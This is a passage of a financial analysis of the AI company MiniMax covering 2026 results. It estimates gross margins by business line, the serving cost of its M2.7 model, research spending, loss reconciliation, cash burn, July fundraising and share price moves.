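The margin for the second half of 2025 was 33.7%. In the next six months, revenue was $68.0 million higher than in that half, but gross profit was only $4.4 million higher, so each extra dollar of sales added less than seven cents of gross profit.

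The move towards business customers should have raised the margin. In its listing document, MiniMax reported margins of 69.4% for the Open Platform and 4.7% for the apps in the first nine months of 2025. If both had kept those margins, the company's overall margin would have been about 46% with the 2026 mix of revenue.

MiniMax has not published separate margins for 2026, but the total limits what they can have been:

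| If the apps' margin was | The Open Platform's margin was |
|---|---|
| −71% | 69% |
| 0% | 28% |
| 4.7% | 25% |
| 25% | 14% |

The first row is hard to believe, because it would mean that the apps, which had only recently begun to make a gross profit, had started losing 71 cents on every dollar of sales. The Open Platform's margin more likely fell from nearly 70% to below 30%. In *LLM losses widened 360%, MiniMax still a 'darling'?* (2026), Dolphin Research put the margin at about 65% for the last quarter of 2025 and suspected that MiniMax was cutting prices to win customers. Most of the fall seems to have come after that quarter.

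### How M2.7 could still have earned more than 25%

MiniMax credits the rise from 12.1% to better infrastructure efficiency. Its results announcement doesn't discuss the fall from late 2025.

Yun's figure covered only M2.7, which was on sale for just the last three and a half months of the half-year. If M2.7 brought in $30 million at a margin of 30%, it earned $9 million, and everything else earned $11.8 million on $86.6 million of sales, a margin of 14%. Yun didn't say which costs the M2.7 figure included. A margin calculated only on API sales would leave out the cost of free trials, idle chips and subscribers who used far more than they paid for.

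Subscribers could have lowered MiniMax's margin considerably. If tokens that sell for $1 through the API cost MiniMax 70 cents to produce, a subscriber who pays $10 and uses $20 worth of tokens costs $14 to serve. If the Token Plan brought in about $9.5 million, as estimated earlier, and the rest of the business kept the 33.7% margin of late 2025, subscribers would have had to use tokens worth nearly four times their fees to pull the company's overall margin down to 17.9%. The spring allowances were large enough for that. MiniMax's decision at the end of May to deduct usage at API prices suggests that heavy users had become expensive.

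The launch of M3, which came after Yun spoke, could also explain the fall. If M3 had a 25% margin at its launch prices, it would have lost 50 cents on each dollar of sales after MiniMax halved those prices, unless it also became cheaper to run. By the earlier estimate, June revenue was about $34 million. To produce the reported total, June must have earned almost nothing before research costs if the margin from January to May was 25%, or lost about $7 million if it was 33.7%.

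Efficiency improved, but perhaps too late to help much. According to Huxiu's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026), MiniMax said in late August that in just over two months it had tripled the amount of text its models could process with the same computing power. Most of that period fell after the accounts closed on 30 June.

Computing prices may also be a factor. MiniMax pays Alibaba's cloud business its standard rates, which can change, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders. MiniMax spent $75.6 million on these services in the first half of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. But that sum covers training as well as serving customers, and the circular doesn't separate the effect of higher prices from that of greater use.

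### Estimating what M2.7 costs to serve

An outsider can make a rough estimate from public benchmarks. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs M2.5 and M2.7 on different chips and measures how many tokens each chip processes per dollar, counting input and output together. Each test request contains about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

At M2.7's list prices without caching, such a request costs the customer $0.0024 for input and $0.0012 for output. That is $0.0036 for 9,000 tokens, or $0.40 per million. The gross margin, counting only the cost of computing, is then

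$$m=1-\frac{1}{p\,u\,T}$$

where $p$ is the price per million tokens, $T$ is the benchmark result in millions of tokens per dollar, and $u$ is utilisation, the share of the rented computing capacity that does paid work. MiniMax has to rent enough chips for its busiest hours, so some of them sit idle at night or at weekends. With $p$ at $0.40, the formula gives these margins:

| Benchmark result, tokens per dollar | Margin at 50% utilisation | Margin at 80% utilisation |
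|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0% | 38% |
| 6.7 million | 25% | 53% |
| 10 million | 50% | 69% |

To match Yun's 25% at half utilisation, a chip has to process about 6.7 million tokens per dollar in the benchmark. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that is about 3,700 tokens a second. Readers can compare this threshold with SemiAnalysis's result for a particular chip, provided they choose a result at a realistic speed, because serving more customers at once makes each token cheaper but each customer's answer slower.

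The margin on agent work is harder to estimate because of caching. If a service earns a 25% margin on the benchmark request, and an output token costs four times as much to produce as an input token, as in the price list, then a million input tokens cost $0.225 to process and a million output tokens cost $0.90. The coding session described earlier sold for $0.29 and contained 100,000 new input tokens, 40,000 output tokens and 3.4 million tokens read from the cache. If reading from the cache costs nothing, the session costs about six cents to serve, and the margin is 80%.

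That is too optimistic for a model with full attention. To write each token, M2.7 has to read the stored keys and values for all the text so far, which averages 50,000 tokens in this session, about six times as much as in the benchmark. If output therefore costs six times as much, serving the session costs 24 cents and the margin falls to 18%.

The true figure probably lies between 18% and 80%, because reading stored text is only part of the cost of writing a token. That makes Yun's claim believable for API sales, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The range also shows why a company can misjudge its costs as customers move from short questions to long agent sessions.

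### Why one loss fell and the other doubled

Gross profit didn't cover the $27.0 million that MiniMax spent on selling and distribution in the first half, although it had cut that spending by 18% from a year earlier. Research and development cost more than 14 times the gross profit. Research and development spending rose by 139%, from $124.3 million to about $297 million, mainly because MiniMax rented more computing for training. Pay for all 568 employees, including shares and options, came to $68.9 million, so at least $228 million of that spending went on things other than pay.

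MiniMax's research spending rose by $172.5 million while its revenue rose by $86.1 million, so the gap between them widened. In percentage terms, research spending grew more slowly than revenue, which grew 283%, and MiniMax presents this as a sign of efficiency. Research spending fell from 409% of revenue to 255%.

MiniMax's net loss nevertheless fell by 11%, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. The company's own reconciliation explains the difference, in millions of dollars:

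| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Less: fair value loss | 253.9 | 31.0 |
| Less: pay in shares and options | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| Less: listing costs | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Adjusted net loss | 138.7 | 293.0 |

Converting the preferred shares at the listing reduced the fair value loss by $222.9 million but saved the company no cash. Its other costs rose by more than its gross profit. This is reflected in the adjusted loss, which was 2.6 times the $112 million loss for the second half of 2025.

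### Cheaper inference and falling prices

Management expects the gross margin to recover. In Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026), Yan says the planned cut in M3.1's running cost, to a third of M3's at launch, will probably raise the margin even with lower prices. MiniMax is also adapting its models to Chinese chips, which would give it more suppliers.

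Whether this works depends on how much of the saving MiniMax has to pass on to customers. Suppose a batch of tokens sells for $100 and costs $82 to produce, which matches the company's first-half margin of 18%. If the cost falls to a third, about $27, and MiniMax halves the price, it earns $23 instead of $18 and its margin rises to 45%. If competition forces it to cut the price by two-thirds, its margin returns to 18% and it earns only $6. Customers would then have to use three times as many tokens to keep gross profit the same.

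Doubters have good reason to fear the second outcome. Yun's interviewer pointed out in May that DeepSeek was making permanent its steep discount on the V4 Pro model. Huxiu notes that rivals now replace their models every few months.

But not every rival is cutting prices. 智东西's *“智能vs成本”这道送命题，被MiniMax破解了？* (2026) reports that with Kimi K3, Moonshot raised its price per million tokens from ¥6.5 to ¥20 for input and from ¥27 to ¥100 for output. Two days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power. A company with a strong enough model can evidently raise its prices, at least while computing power is scarce.

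Yan also argues that cheaper inference makes research cheaper, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as answering customers. The argument is sound, but a company racing its competitors may spend the savings on more training.

Dolphin Research suggests comparing each year's revenue with the previous year's spending on training, since a company earns most of a model's revenue after paying to build it. In March, the firm expected MiniMax's 2026 revenue to be just over $130 million, about half of what MiniMax had spent on research in 2025. MiniMax nearly reached that revenue by June. If its 2026 revenue reaches $420 million to $500 million, as the August run rate implies, it will be 1.7 to 2 times the 2025 research spending.

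Revenue has to cover the cost of serving customers before it can pay for developing models. At the first-half gross margin of 17.9%, those sales would leave $75 million to $90 million, or about a third of the 2025 research bill. A full year of sales at the August rate of $800 million would produce $143 million of gross profit at the same margin, or $555 million at the Open Platform's old margin of 69.4%. Both figures are below the $594 million a year that research was costing in the first half.

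Research will probably soon cost much more. In its circular, MiniMax said it planned to spend an additional $92.6 million a month on research and infrastructure until the end of 2027. Together with the first half's monthly average of $49.5 million, that is about $1.7 billion a year, though some of the money will buy equipment that lasts longer than one model. Caixin Global reported that Yan planned an M3-Pro model with about three trillion parameters, 13 times as many as M2.7. MiniMax also proposed raising the limit on its 2026 purchases from Alibaba's cloud business from $115 million to $300 million. To reach the new limit, it would have to spend three times as much there in the second half of the year as in the first.

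### Cash and the July fundraising

MiniMax used up cash faster than its adjusted loss suggests. Its cash and similar assets rose from $1.05 billion to $1.32 billion in the first half, but it received about $675 million from its listing, after costs, and borrowed another $98 million from banks. Without that money, its cash would have fallen by about $500 million.

Much of the difference between the cash MiniMax used and its $293.0 million adjusted loss was spending on future operations. Prepayments and similar assets rose by $249 million, and property and equipment by $73 million. MiniMax would have used even more cash if the amount it owed suppliers had not risen by $112 million since December. The balance sheet therefore supports 奇点湃's view that MiniMax was burning money faster even as its reported loss narrowed.

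In July, MiniMax sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, increasing the number of shares by 11%. It also issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which pay no interest and fall due in 2027. The two sales raised HK$15.9 billion after costs, or about $2.0 billion. Caixin Global put the company's cash above $3 billion in August.

At the first half's rate of spending, $3 billion would last three years. With the additional $92.6 million a month in spending, it would last about 17 months, though the large prepayments may not recur. By 21 August, MiniMax had already used 74% of the money from its January listing, which it had originally expected to last until 2030. A Shanghai listing could raise more money.

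MiniMax may also have to pay its bondholders about $830 million in 2027. They can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$335 each instead, but that makes sense only if the shares are worth more.

The shares were below that price in late August:

| Date in 2026 | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 2 March, close | HK$752.50 |
| 18 June | HK$497.60 |
| 14 July, sale of new shares | HK$268.00 |
| 27 August, midday | HK$314.00 |

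The June price comes from Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts*. There was no share split in this period, so the 58% fall in the share price from March to late August was a real loss for investors. The March price and market value imply 313.6 million shares, the same number as in June, and the July share sale accounts for the entire increase to 349.2 million by 21 August. The price fell while reported sales were growing faster than analysts had forecast. Sacra's figure of $8.2 billion for MiniMax's market value in mid-October implies a further drop, to about HK$184 a share if the number of shares had not changed.
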